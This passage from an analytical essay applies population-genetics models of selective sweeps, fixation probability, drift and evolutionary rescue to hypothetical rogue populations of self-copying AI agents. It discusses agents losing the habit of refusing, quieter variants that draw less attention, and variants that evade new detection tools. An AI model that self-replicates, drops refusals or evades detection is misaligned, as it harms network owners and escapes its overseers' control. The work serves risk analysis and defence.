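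In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are less confident that breeders will stay in control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objection that people breed animals for traits such as fur and milk, which do not affect control, but will breed AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behavior, and that behavioral tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

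Much of this dispute does not apply to a rogue population, because by definition humans do not control its copying. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But rogue agents would start out domesticated, with habits that their developers had trained into them, and selection would remove only the habits that reduced copying or survival. The habit of refusing is an obvious candidate for removal. If refusals were as common in a rogue population as in Palisade's runs with the larger Qwen model, an agent that had lost the habit would succeed 2.7 times as often per attempt. Politeness in conversation might not affect copying, so it could persist indefinitely.

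Boudry and Friederich also doubt that evolution among very intelligent agents would be blind, since such agents could plan their own evolution. This is plausible for a single lineage, but its plan does not bind its competitors. If one group of agents copies less to preserve some other value and another group does not, the first group loses share whenever copying less lowers its growth rate. To prevent that, the agents would need to enforce the plan across the whole population.

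The time required is also disputed. Boudry thinks that a drive for dominance must either be programmed or arise through thousands of generations of blind selection, and the longest chain in the worm experiment of Guan and colleagues had seven generations. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a complex new drive will appear soon. It is a weaker objection to a change in how often agents use abilities they already have, such as copying themselves, because selection then only has to make an existing variant more common.

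Pathogens can become either milder or more virulent as they evolve, though Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, also finds some reassurance in how often viruses become less lethal. The myxoma virus became less lethal at first, but Visher and colleagues note that it became more virulent again once rabbits evolved resistance. In an epidemic among American house finches, milder strains of a bacterium spread first and harsher ones later replaced them. Whether rogue agents became milder or more virulent would depend on what gets them removed, including whether takedowns spare some variants. A quieter variant would not necessarily be a smaller problem. In the example above, B copies less and draws less attention than A, but it ends up on 64% of the hosts, whereas A alone would have stopped at 50%.

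## How many copying generations does a favored variant need to take over?

In the early twentieth century, naturalists were unsure whether natural selection mattered much, because it might work too slowly. *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks* recounts how early mathematical models settled the question by showing that most beneficial mutations disappear by chance, but that evolution has had enough time for some to spread through whole populations. A rogue population of AI agents might have only months before defenders broke it up, so how long a variant takes to spread matters more for them.

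The formulas below assume that s stays constant and that the variant has survived its first few generations, when chance often removes it.

### The logistic curve

Dividing both sides of the replicator equation, dp/dt = s p(1 − p), by p(1 − p) gives

d/dt ln[p/(1 − p)] = s

The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, so the odds grow exponentially and the share follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic. If we count whole generations, as the Wright–Fisher model does, the odds multiply by exactly 1 + s each time. For small s this makes almost no difference. At s = 1 it does, because the odds double each generation instead of growing 2.7-fold. The time a variant needs to go from share p₀ to share p₁ is then

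t = [logit(p₁) − logit(p₀)] / ln(1 + s)

where logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. *Population genetics of cancer cell clones* uses this formula to work out how fast one clone of tumour cells replaces another. It too has to assume values of s, because nobody had measured the strength of selection among tumour clones.

The table shows a variant growing from 1 agent in 10,000 to 99% of the population. To get there, its odds (the ratio of agents with the variant to agents without it) have to grow about 990,000-fold. Rounding makes some rows add up to one more or one less than the total.

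| s | Generations from 0.01% to 10% | From 10% to 90% | From 90% to 99% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 705 | 442 | 241 | 1,387 |
| 5% | 144 | 90 | 49 | 283 |
| 10% | 74 | 46 | 25 | 145 |
| 50% | 17 | 11 | 6 | 34 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 20 |

At every strength of selection, the variant spends half of the wait below 10% of the population. With s = 5%, it reaches only 1.3% after 100 generations but 63% after 200. A sample of a few dozen agents at generation 100 would probably not include it, although more than a third of the sweep would already be over.

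The starting share affects the wait much less than s does, because the wait depends on the share's logarithm. At s = 5%, a variant that starts at 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 needs 47 more generations, about a sixth more. Halving s to 2.5% would double the wait.

### Starting from a single agent

A variant that begins as one agent in a population of N has a share of 1/N. If we count the sweep as finished when only one resident is left, at a share of 1 − 1/N, the formula simplifies for small s to

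t ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

*Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives this result for organisms that carry one copy of each gene, which is also the right case for agents. With s = 5%, the sweep takes about 276 generations among 1,000 agents and about twice as long, 553 generations, among a million.

If i agents carry the variant at the start, the time falls to (2 ln N − ln i)/s. *Mutation, drift and selection in single-driver hematologic malignancy* uses this form for a mutation in blood-forming cells. If ten agents hit on the same improvement, it would therefore take over about 46 generations sooner than if only one did.

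Both estimates treat the variant's growth as smooth from the first agent onwards, but a variant that survives has usually had more copies than average early on, so it tends to reach a given share sooner than they predict. Under the smooth formula, a variant that starts as one in a million spends 42% of its sweep below a 10% share. Stephan's estimate for fruit flies, which allows for chance, is about 35%. A variant that happens to reach 20 carriers sooner also reaches every later share sooner, which is probably why fixation times can vary substantially even in very large populations, as *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* reports. The table gives typical times, and a single sweep could easily take a few dozen generations more or less at s = 5%.

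### From generations to days

The calendar time a takeover needs is the number of copying generations multiplied by the length of one generation. The next table uses generation lengths of 54 minutes (the chain that Air and colleagues ran), about 1.4 days (the worm of Guan and colleagues), and ten days (explained below the table).

| s | At 54 minutes per generation | At 1.4 days | At 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
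| 1% | 52 days | 5.3 years | 38 years |
| 5% | 11 days | 13 months | 7.7 years |
| 10% | 5 days | 7 months | 4 years |
| 50% | 31 hours | 7 weeks | 11 months |
| 100% | 18 hours | 4 weeks | 7 months |

The 54-minute figure comes from a single run in which every hop succeeded against a prepared target. In repeated tests, the same model succeeded 33% of the time. At that rate, if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, an agent would need nearly three hours per copy, plus the time to find a target.

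The worm's 1.4 days may be too long, because the network was filling up. It may also be too short, because the 5.1 generations used to calculate it are the average length of the longest chain of copies in each run, and most copies belonged to shorter chains. Guan and colleagues also served all the worm's copies from a shared pool of graphics processors, which they note may have sped up its spread.

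A more basic problem is that both experiments measured how fast agents copy when free hosts are available. In a full population, as in the example of types A and B, a copying generation lasts as long as the average agent does. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If agents lasted about ten days on average, so would a copying generation, and a variant with a 5% advantage would need almost eight years to take over. If defenders removed agents faster without shrinking the population, generations would be shorter and the variant would take over sooner.

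### One expansion is too short

The period of population growth is too short for a better copier to take over, even though agents copy fastest then. Growth from one agent to ten million takes only 23 doublings, while the takeovers in the first table take hundreds of generations.

If one resident and one variant agent start together with plenty of free hosts, and the variant's growth rate is 10% higher, the variant will have multiplied by 10^7.7 by the time the residents have multiplied by 10^7. It will then outnumber them about five to one. In general, if the residents multiply by G and the variant's growth rate is higher by a fraction g, the ratio of variants to residents multiplies by G^g. Filling the 33-host network of Guan and colleagues would have multiplied this ratio by only 1.4.

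This variant reached its five-to-one lead after starting with half of the population. If a variant first appears when 1,000 agents are running, the population has only a 10,000-fold expansion left. The variant's odds multiply by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, which takes it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400. To match the residents' numbers by the time they reached ten million, it would have to grow 1.75 times as fast as they do. If it first appeared among 100,000 agents, it would have to grow 3.5 times as fast.

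Stein, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Selective sweep probabilities in spatially expanding populations*, using a model in which further mutants can also arise. When a population grows exponentially without competition, a single mutant is unlikely to become dominant unless it grows several times as fast as the original type. Changing the mutation rate made relatively little difference.

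A 10% higher growth rate is a modest advantage only if few agents are lost, because a small change in copying or removal has a large effect on net growth when the two nearly cancel. *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies* models a tumour whose cells divide at a rate of 0.14 a day while the tumour grows at 0.01 a day, so cells die at 0.13 a day. A mutation that lowers the death rate to 0.123, a cut of about 5%, raises net growth by 70%. Over a ten-million-fold expansion, the ratio of mutant to non-mutant cells would rise by a factor of 10^4.9, or roughly 80,000. In that model, a mutation with a 70% growth advantage is usually still rare in small tumours and close to universal in large ones.

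A rogue population that lost agents almost as fast as it made them would go through many more generations on its way to ten million, so a favored variant could gain much of its share during the expansion. But a population that met little resistance would fill its hosts with nearly the same mix of agents it began with.

In that second case, the rest of the sweep depends on turnover, as new agents replace those that disappear. The variant that made up 1 in 400 agents at the end of the expansion had an advantage of about 7% per doubling. If it kept a 7% advantage per generation after the hosts were full, it would need another 156 generations to reach 99%. With ten-day lifespans, that is more than four years. The advantage might not stay the same, though. In the earlier example, it switched between types A and B once free hosts became scarce.

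### Many variants at once

A real population would probably contain many variants with different growth rates. Let variant i have share pᵢ and growth rate rᵢ, and let r̄ be the average growth rate of the whole population. Each share then changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Multiplying by rᵢ and adding up all the variants gives the change in the average:

dr̄/dt = Σ pᵢrᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = Var(r)

The average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates. This is the continuous-time form of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which he published in 1930. If growth rates average 0.10 a day with a standard deviation of 0.02, the variance is 0.0004, and selection raises the average by 0.0004 each day. After a month the average would be about 0.112, if the standard deviation stayed the same. Doubling the standard deviation would make the average rise four times as fast.

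As the best variant takes over, the variance in growth rate falls towards zero, and the average growth rate stops rising until new variants arise. With only two types, the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in their growth rates, where p is one type's share of the population, so the average rises fastest when each type makes up half the population.

*Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that this form is exact for growth rates measured continuously, but not for copies per generation, which need the version Harris derives. Both versions assume copying without errors.

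A population's growth cannot keep speeding up for long, although the theorem also seems to predict that it will. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), Fisher's answer was that total growth has to stay close to zero in the long run. A worsening environment, mostly better competitors, therefore has to cancel whatever selection gains. In a full rogue population with the same variance as before, selection would add 0.0004 a day to the average growth rate and tougher competition for hosts would take 0.0004 away. The number of agents would stay flat while the population's composition changed, so a steady count of infected machines would not mean that the agents on them were unchanged.

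When growth rates depend on the number of agents of each type, the cancellation need not be exact, and average growth can fall even while selection is strong. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) proves a modified version of the theorem for this case, in which the variance in growth rates determines how fast the shares of the types change, whether or not average growth rises.

### Two measured sweeps

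Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, recorded sweeps among very small language models. The experiment started from a model with about 27,000 parameters that could write out a program, its "genome". This program trained the next model to write out the same program. Mistakes in writing out the program were heritable mutations. The population had room for 100 models, and every model had the same computing budget for its own training and for making offspring.

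Only about 5.5% of the ancestor's offspring were exact copies, but two mutations raised that rate. In generation 2, a model with the first mutation made 12 exact copies among 21 offspring. In generation 3, a descendant with a second mutation made 21 among 25. If we measure fitness by the number of exact copies, the second mutation gave an advantage of about 75% over the first alone (21/12). Only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce at that stage, so the new type started as roughly one in ten of those. The formula predicts that it would reach 99% of them after about 12 more generations, around generation 15. When the run ended after 16 generations, all 88 models that could still reproduce carried both mutations. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because s was estimated from only two models, with 21 and 25 offspring.

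The best test for a small advantage comes from bacteria. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* growing on glucose, diluting them a hundredfold each day and letting them regrow. In *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, Stanek, Cooper and Lenski (2009) tracked a mutation in one population that adds a single letter of DNA near two genes involved in building the cell wall. They sequenced bacteria from frozen samples and found the mutation in none of 51 at generation 500, 14 of 31 at generation 1,000, and 29 of 30 at generation 1,500.

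When the researchers put the mutation into the ancestral strain, its fitness was 1.05, where fitness is the ratio of two growth rates. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin 2010) shows that, for cells that divide in two, multiplying the excess over 1 by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the advantage per generation. So s is about 3.5% here, not 5%. With the same correction, the 10% faster growth in the ten-million-agent example becomes an advantage of 7% per doubling.

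The population had an effective size of about 30 million. A mutation with s = 3.5% that began in one cell would need about 490 generations to reach 45%, its share in the sample from generation 1,000. The first half of the sweep therefore fits the formula if the mutation arose around generation 500. The samples are consistent with that timing but don't establish it.

The second half of the mutation's spread doesn't fit the prediction. Going from 45% to 97% should have taken about 100 generations, and by generation 1,500 only about one cell in 28 million should still have lacked the mutation, but one of the 30 bacteria sampled did.

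Stanek and colleagues found out why by taking five bacteria with the mutation and five without it from generation 1,000, and competing each carrier against each non-carrier. The carriers' average fitness relative to the non-carriers was only 1.0075, because by then the non-carriers had beneficial mutations of their own and were no longer like the ancestor. With Chevin's correction, s was about 0.5%. At that rate, carriers would rise from 45% of the population at generation 1,000 to 92% at generation 1,500, and a sample of 30 would contain two or three non-carriers. The actual sample contained one, which is compatible with that prediction.

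In this case, the formula works only if the variant's advantage is measured against the agents it is competing with at the time. A variant with a 5% advantage over the original release could spread several times more slowly than the first table suggests if other agents have improved since then.

Even against a fixed rival, s may not be constant. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* describes tests of five beneficial mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment, including one in the same stretch of control DNA. The mutations' effects depended on how common the mutants were, although researchers had thought they were beneficial under all conditions.

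## When does chance outweigh selection in a small population?

A favored variant may need hundreds of generations to take over, but most disappear long before that. Even if a lone carrier leaves one or two copies, each copy runs the same risk of leaving none. That risk changes if the whole population grows or shrinks, so this section first assumes that the number of agents stays constant.

### Surviving the first generations

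In 1927, J. B. S. Haldane calculated the odds that a new favored variant survives, using what is now called a branching process, in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring independently of the others. The assumption of independence suits a new variant because its few carriers rarely compete with one another for hosts.

Let q be the chance that a lone carrier's descendants eventually die out. If the carrier leaves k copies, the descendants of all k have to die out, which happens with probability q^k. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, averaging q^k over all values of k gives

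q = e^(−(1+s)(1−q))

Writing S for the chance of survival, 1 − q, and taking logarithms turns this into

−ln(1 − S) = (1 + s)S

For small S, the left side is about S + S²/2. Subtracting S from both sides leaves S²/2 ≈ sS, so

S ≈ 2s

A 5% advantage therefore gives a new variant about a 10% chance of surviving. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, adds two terms to the approximation, S = 2s − 8s²/3 + 28s³/9, which lowers the figure to 9.4%. Using 2s alone fails for large advantages. For the variant with setup notes, whose s might be as high as 0.87, 2s exceeds 100%, while solving the full equation gives 76%.

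Most losses come early. At s = 5%, about 70% of new variants vanish within five generations and 80% within ten. Variants with no advantage do almost as well (84% vanish within ten generations), so early survival is very weak evidence that a variant is better. Bürger also shows that at s = 5%, the share of variants still alive comes within a tenth of its final value after at most 47 generations, while a full sweep among 1,000 agents takes about 276.

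A variant is less likely to die out as it gains carriers. If each carrier's line has a 90.6% chance of dying out, seven carriers have an even chance that at least one line lasts, and 31 carriers have a 95% chance. Population geneticists call a variant established once it is common enough that loss by chance is unlikely. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, proved Haldane's result for a broad class of models with constant population size by splitting a variant's rise into phases. Nearly all the risk of loss falls in the first phase, which ends when the number of carriers is well above 1/s, which is 20 for a 5% advantage.

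Even if ten agents make the same improvement at once, there is a 37% chance that all ten lines die out eventually.

Early luck considerably speeds up the growth of variants that survive. Averaged over all variants, including those that die out, the number of carriers grows by 5% a generation. After a while, nearly all the carriers belong to the 9.4% of variants that last, so those variants have, on average, about eleven times as many carriers as the smooth growth formula predicts.

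### When the number of hosts is limited

The branching process has no ceiling, whereas a variant in a population of 20 agents needs only 20 carriers to reach fixation, which means 100% of the population. Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, derived a formula that allows for this. Let u(p) be the chance that a variant with share p eventually reaches fixation. A generation of copying changes the share at random, but the chance of eventual fixation, averaged over all those possible changes, must stay the same. In the Wright–Fisher model, the share rises by about sp(1 − p) on average and varies around that with variance p(1 − p)/N. For small changes, the condition becomes

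s p(1 − p) u′ + [p(1 − p)/(2N)] u″ = 0

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving u″ = −2Ns u′. Since u must be 0 when nobody carries the variant and 1 when everybody does, the solution is

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A single agent has a share of 1/N, so its variant's chance of fixation is

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura's paper mostly uses the formula for organisms with two copies of each gene, which has 4N in the denominator instead of 2N. The method also covers organisms with one copy, so it applies to agents.

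With s = 5%, the formula gives a favored variant an 11% chance of taking over a population of 20 and a 9.5% chance of taking over one of 10,000. These chances are similar, but selection contributes much less in the smaller population. A variant with no advantage has a 1/N chance of taking over, because every agent is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually fill the population. That chance is 5% among 20 agents and 0.01% among 10,000. The favored variant is therefore only 2.2 times as likely to take over as a neutral one in the smaller population, but about 950 times as likely in the larger. If defenders watched one variant replace all the others on a network of 20 machines, roughly the number that the worm of Guan and colleagues reached on average, they would have only weak evidence that the variant was better at copying.

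Harmful variants can also take over a small population. With s = −2% and N = 20, a variant has a 3.3% chance of reaching fixation. If ten such variants arose for every variant with a 5% advantage, about three harmful ones would reach fixation for each favored one, and the population would get slightly worse at copying over time. Among 10,000 agents, the same harmful variant has essentially no chance of fixation.

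These figures are nearly exact for small s. At s = 10% and N = 1,000, Kimura's approximation gives 18.1%, while Bürger reports a true value of 17.6% for the Wright–Fisher model, which matches the branching process. The approximation is always too high.

The choice of model makes a bigger difference. The Moran model, the main alternative to Wright–Fisher, replaces agents one at a time instead of a whole generation at once. A single carrier's chance is then

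P = [1 − 1/(1 + s)] / [1 − 1/(1 + s)^N]

At s = 5%, the variant's chance of taking over under the Moran model is 7.6% in a population of 20 agents and 4.8% in one of 10,000, so in a large population the chance is about s rather than 2s. Chance matters more in this model because lifespans vary, and an agent that happens to last a long time makes many copies. Agents with constant copying and removal rates, such as types A and B in the earlier example, are closer to the Moran model, so Haldane's 2s is about double their actual chance in a large population.

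### The threshold

Suppose two types each make up half of a population of N agents, and one has a 1% advantage. The better type takes over 99.995% of the time when N is 1,000, but only 52.5% of the time when N is ten, because chance eliminates one type before selection has had time to add up. When selection is this weak relative to chance, the better type's expected total gain in share is only N times its gain in the first generation. Kimura credits this result to Alan Robertson. With ten agents, the expected gain is 0.25 percentage points in the first generation and 2.5 points in all.

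Selection is usually considered weak compared with drift when |s| is below about 1/(2N_e), where N_e is the effective population size. The table shows this threshold and the chances of fixation for a variant that starts in a single agent, assuming that N_e equals the actual number of agents.

| N_e | Selection is weak if the size of s is below | Fixation if s = +1% | Fixation if neutral | Fixation if s = −1% |
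|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10.9% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 2.0% | 0.01% | practically 0 |

The boundary isn't sharp, and some textbooks put it at 1/N_e. At 1/(2N_e), a favored variant reaches fixation about 1.6 times as often as a neutral one, and a harmful variant about 0.6 times as often. With an effective size of ten, it hardly matters whether a variant improves or worsens copying by 1%. With an effective size of 10,000, only the variant that improves copying has a meaningful chance of fixation.

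### Why the effective size can be far below the head count

In the Wright–Fisher model, every agent has nearly the same prospects, so the number of copies per agent has a variance of about 1. Among real agents, the number would probably vary much more. An agent lucky enough to run on a server with a good graphics processor and a fast connection might make dozens of copies, while most others made none.

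If V is the variance in the number of copies per agent, Haldane's result generalizes to

S ≈ 2s/V

and the effective size of a steady population is about N/V. (The Moran model has V = 2, which is why a variant's chance there is about s.) For example, suppose that a random tenth of 10,000 agents land on good hosts in each generation and make all the copies, about ten each. V is then 10, so a variant with a 5% advantage has a 1% chance of survival instead of 10%. The population drifts like one of 1,000, and the threshold for effective selection rises from 0.005% to 0.05%.

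To check the effect of variance in the number of copies, Bürger calculated the chance of fixation in two ways for N = 1,000 and s = 10%. Both methods gave 3.9% when the variance was five times the mean, 18% when it equaled the mean, and 33% when it was half the mean. So chance matters less than Haldane's formula implies if agents copy more evenly than under a Poisson distribution, for instance because each keeps trying until it has made one copy and then stops.

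So a steadier copier can be more likely to survive than a faster one. A variant with s = 1% and V = 1 has a 2% chance of surviving, while one with s = 5% and V = 10 has a 1% chance. The second would spread much faster if it survived.

Besides differences between hosts, repeated population crashes can lower the effective size, because every agent alive after a crash descends from the few that survived it.

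### Luck that large numbers do not average out

Dividing by V works only if the variance is finite, and sometimes a few enormous successes dominate the total. An agent that stumbles on a cloud account with a large unused budget might start thousands of copies before anyone closes the account. Birkner, Boenkost and colleagues (2023), in *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population*, analyzed a model in which the chance of leaving k copies falls in proportion to k^(−1−α), with α between 1 and 2. A smaller α means more frequent large successes, and the variance is infinite in the limit of a large population. They proved that a single favored agent then has a chance of about

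(αs)^(1/(α−1))

Okada and Hallatschek (2021) had reached the same formula, apart from a constant, by a less rigorous argument in *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*. With α = 1.5, a variant with a 5% advantage has a 0.56% chance of taking over a large population, and one with a 2.5% advantage has a 0.14% chance. Halving the advantage therefore cuts the chance to a quarter, rather than to a half as in Haldane's formula.

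In a more extreme case, one parent occasionally produces a large share of a generation. Marine animals that release millions of eggs may come close to this. Eldon and Wakeley (2006), in *Coalescent processes when the distribution of offspring number among individuals is highly skewed*, found that a simple model of such a population can behave in five different ways as the population becomes large. Only one of these matches standard population genetics, and the others make drastically different predictions about genetic diversity.

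Suppose that once every ten generations, the copies of one randomly chosen agent replace a fifth of all the others in a rogue population. The random change in a variant's share would then be as large, on average, as in a Wright–Fisher population of about 250. This holds whether there are 100,000 agents or ten million, because the event always affects the same fraction of them. If the event happened every four generations instead, a rare variant with a 5% advantage would grow by 22% between events and lose 20% at each one, for a net loss of about 3%. It could spread only if one of its own carriers happened to be the agent whose copies replaced the others. N_e is a rough guide at best here, since it measures how large the random changes are but not whether they come as many small steps or a few big ones.

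Selection itself can also vary at random. A change in detection software might make a variant much better than the residents in one generation and much worse in the next, and this affects all its carriers together, however many there are. Kimura showed that such a variant can disappear even from a very large population although it is favored on average. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance in s, and a variant that starts at 1% of the population has only about a 3% chance of taking over. An average advantage of 1% with swings of about 32 percentage points either way fits this example. The ratio of the variant's numbers to the residents' is then multiplied by 1.33 in a good generation and by 0.69 in a bad one, so one of each reduces the ratio by 8% (1.33 × 0.69 = 0.92).

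### Waiting for a variant that survives

The chance of survival for one variant has to be combined with how often such variants arise. McCandlish and Stoltzfus, in *Modeling evolution using the probability of fixation*, trace the history of models that multiply the rate at which new mutations originate by their probability of fixation. Here NU favored variants arise per generation, where U is each agent's chance of acquiring a heritable advantage, and a share of about 2s survives. The average wait for the first survivor is therefore

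1/(2NUs)

The next table assumes s = 5% and U = 1 in 100,000, and adds the time the sweep itself would take.

| Agents | Generations until the first surviving variant | Generations for its sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 184 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 276 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 553 |

The wait for a first surviving variant takes up nearly all of the takeover time in a small population, while the sweep takes up nearly all of it in a large one. At 1.4 days per generation, the wait in a population of 1,000 would be almost four years. The sum of the two columns is less reliable for a million agents, because hundreds of other surviving variants would arise during the first one's sweep and compete with it.

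Uneven copying also lengthens the wait, to V/(2NUs). With V = 10, the wait among 1,000 agents would be 10,000 generations. NU neutral variants arise per generation and each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so neutral variants reach fixation at rate U whatever the population size. A larger population therefore produces successful favored variants more often, but not successful neutral ones.

More than nine in ten favored variants die out even with a 5% advantage, but a large population quickly produces enough of them that at least one is likely to survive and take over. With 24 independent attempts, the chance of at least one survivor is 90%. The 1,000 agents that looked for improvements in the earlier example start about ten favored variants per generation, so they would reach 24 in less than three generations.

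By the same reasoning, a small population that changes only by accident is little cause for concern. With 20 agents and U = 1 in 100,000, a favored variant would arise once in 5,000 generations, and one would reach fixation about once in 45,000. The chance of fixation within 100 generations is about 0.2%. If the 20 agents searched for improvements, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of finding one per generation, the wait for fixation would fall to about 45 generations. How often agents find heritable improvements therefore matters at least as much as the 2s probability that an improvement reaches fixation.

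The attempts also have to be independent. If ten variants depend on the same model provider, one change to its access rules could remove all ten, so for that risk they count as a single attempt.

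## How do growth and decline change a new variant's chance of survival?

A new variant with a 5% advantage survives 9.4% of the time if the number of agents stays constant. A rogue population would seldom be that steady, because it would grow while free hosts were plentiful and shrink when defenders removed agents faster than the agents copied themselves. Either change alters how many surviving copies an average agent leaves.

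The branching process needs one adjustment. If the population goes from N_t agents to N_(t+1) in the next copying generation, an average agent leaves N_(t+1)/N_t surviving copies, and a carrier of the variant leaves 1 + s times as many. Warren Ewens put this number into Haldane's equation in 1967. If S_t is the chance that the descendants of one carrier in generation t never die out, then

1 − S_t = exp[−(1 + s)(N_(t+1)/N_t) S_(t+1)]

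Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, solved this equation for several patterns of growth and decline. If the population grows by the same fraction r every generation, S is the same in every generation too, and for small s and r

S ≈ 2(s + r)

Growth helps a new variant survive just as a larger advantage would. With an advantage of s = 5% and growth of r = 10%, the approximation gives a 30% chance of survival, which is somewhat too high. The table uses the full equation.

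| Change in population per generation | Ordinary lineage survives | Variant with s = 5% | Variant with s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100% | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| +10% | 18% | 26% | 44% |
| 0 | practically 0 | 9% | 31% |
| −3% | 0 | 4% | 27% |
| −10% | 0 | 0 | 14% |

With 10% growth, the favored variant's chance of survival nearly triples, but an ordinary lineage (the descendants of one resident agent) now survives 18% of the time. If the population doubles every generation, a 5% advantage makes almost no difference to survival.

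Survival during an expansion is therefore weak evidence of an advantage. Suppose one new lineage in 100 has a 5% advantage and the rest have none. In a steady population of 10,000 agents, about 91% of the lineages that eventually took over would have the advantage. In a population growing by 10% a generation, only about 1.5% of the surviving lineages would have it.

### Surviving without spreading

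Uecker and Hermisson (2011), in *On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment*, derived a general formula in which both the population's growth and the variant's advantage can change over time. A new variant's survival depends on the sum of growth and advantage. Once the variant has many carriers, its share depends only on its advantage, because growth that helps every agent equally does not help a variant gain share.

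Suppose a variant with s = 5% appears in one of 10,000 agents, and the population then grows by 10% a generation until it reaches a million, which takes 48 generations. If the variant survives, it will have about 4,100 carriers on average, or 0.4% of the population. It is then very unlikely to die out by chance, but it would need another 113 generations to reach half the population. An ordinary lineage that survived the same expansion would have about 570 members and would typically take hundreds of generations to die out by chance.

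Growth also reduces the head start that survivors get from early luck, because less lucky variants survive too. With 10% growth, survivors have about four times as many carriers as smooth growth predicts, down from about eleven times in a steady population. By Uecker and Hermisson's method, the average survivor then reaches any given share about 20 generations later than it would in a steady population.

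A variant can even be more likely to survive than a competitor that is outgrowing it. While hosts are plentiful, type B from the earlier example loses share to type A. But when agents copy and disappear at constant rates, the probability that a lone agent's line dies out is its removal rate divided by its copying rate. That is 50% for A (0.5/1.0) and 36% for B (0.25/0.7). B's low removal rate protects it while it is rare, so it is more likely to still be present when the hosts fill up.

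### Early and late arrivals

An expansion ends when free hosts run out. In the logistic model, growth slows in a straight line as the number of agents N approaches K, the number that the hosts can support. Otto and Whitlock found that a variant arising when there are N agents survives with probability

S ≈ 2sK(s + r)/(sK + rN)

where r is now the growth rate in an almost empty environment. With s = 5% and r = 10%, this gives 29% when the population is at 1% of its limit, 15% at half the limit and 10% at the limit. A late variant gets no benefit from the growth that came before it. If the population has overshot to twice the number that the hosts can support, the chance is only 6%, because numbers are about to fall.

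Variants that start early are more likely to survive, but fewer of them start. Suppose the hosts can support a million agents and each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per generation of starting a favored variant. When only 10,000 agents are running, a variant that will survive arises about once in 34 generations. When the hosts are full, one arises every generation. Most surviving variants would therefore start late, as one agent in a million rather than one in 10,000, and their share of the population would have to grow by a larger factor before they took over.

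The formula assumes that crowding affects both types equally, which is not true of A and B. Uecker and Hermisson found that a variant is less likely to survive if crowding raises the removal rate than if it lowers the copying rate by the same amount, because copying and removal are then both more frequent, so chance has more effect. The difference is small when s and r are small.

### When the whole population is shrinking

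If a population shrinks by 10% a generation, an ordinary agent leaves 0.9 surviving copies on average. A variant has to leave more than one to persist, so its advantage s must be above 11% (1/0.9 − 1). A variant with a smaller advantage still gains share as it dies out. If 1,000 of 100,000 agents have a 5% advantage, their share rises from 1% to about 10% over 50 generations, while their number falls from 1,000 to about 59.

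*Evolutionary Rescue* (Bell, 2017) describes this as the difference between relative fitness, which determines how a population's composition changes, and absolute fitness, which determines whether the population grows. Selection works at full strength in a declining population, but the population recovers only if some type can more than replace itself. Biologists call this recovery evolutionary rescue. Conservationists hope for it in endangered species, while doctors and farmers try to prevent it, since the evolution of resistance to antibiotics and pesticides is the same process.

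Suppose defenders introduce a new detection tool that makes a rogue population shrink by a fraction δ each generation, and a variant that evades the tool has an advantage s greater than δ. Carriers may already exist when the tool arrives. If their share is p₀ and the population starts with N₀ agents, there are N₀p₀ of them. Others arise during the decline. If each agent has a chance u per generation of becoming a carrier, the expected number of new ones is N₀u in the first generation, N₀u(1 − δ) in the second and so on, which adds up to N₀u/δ. Each carrier founds a lasting line with probability of about 2(s − δ), so the chance that at least one does is

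P = 1 − exp[−2(s − δ)N₀(p₀ + u/δ)]

This result comes from Orr and Unckless (2014), *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*. They assume that conditions worsen suddenly and then stay the same, that a single heritable change is enough for rescue, and that s − δ is small. Carriers are rare at first, and each carrier's line succeeds or fails independently. The population is well mixed and receives no newcomers.

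For illustration, suppose the tool shrinks the population by 10% a generation, carriers grow by 5% a generation (so s = 15%), and u is 1 in 100,000.

| Agents when the tool arrives | Chance of rescue with no carriers at the start | With 1 in 10,000 already carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same tool would almost certainly eradicate a population of 1,000 and almost certainly fail against a million.

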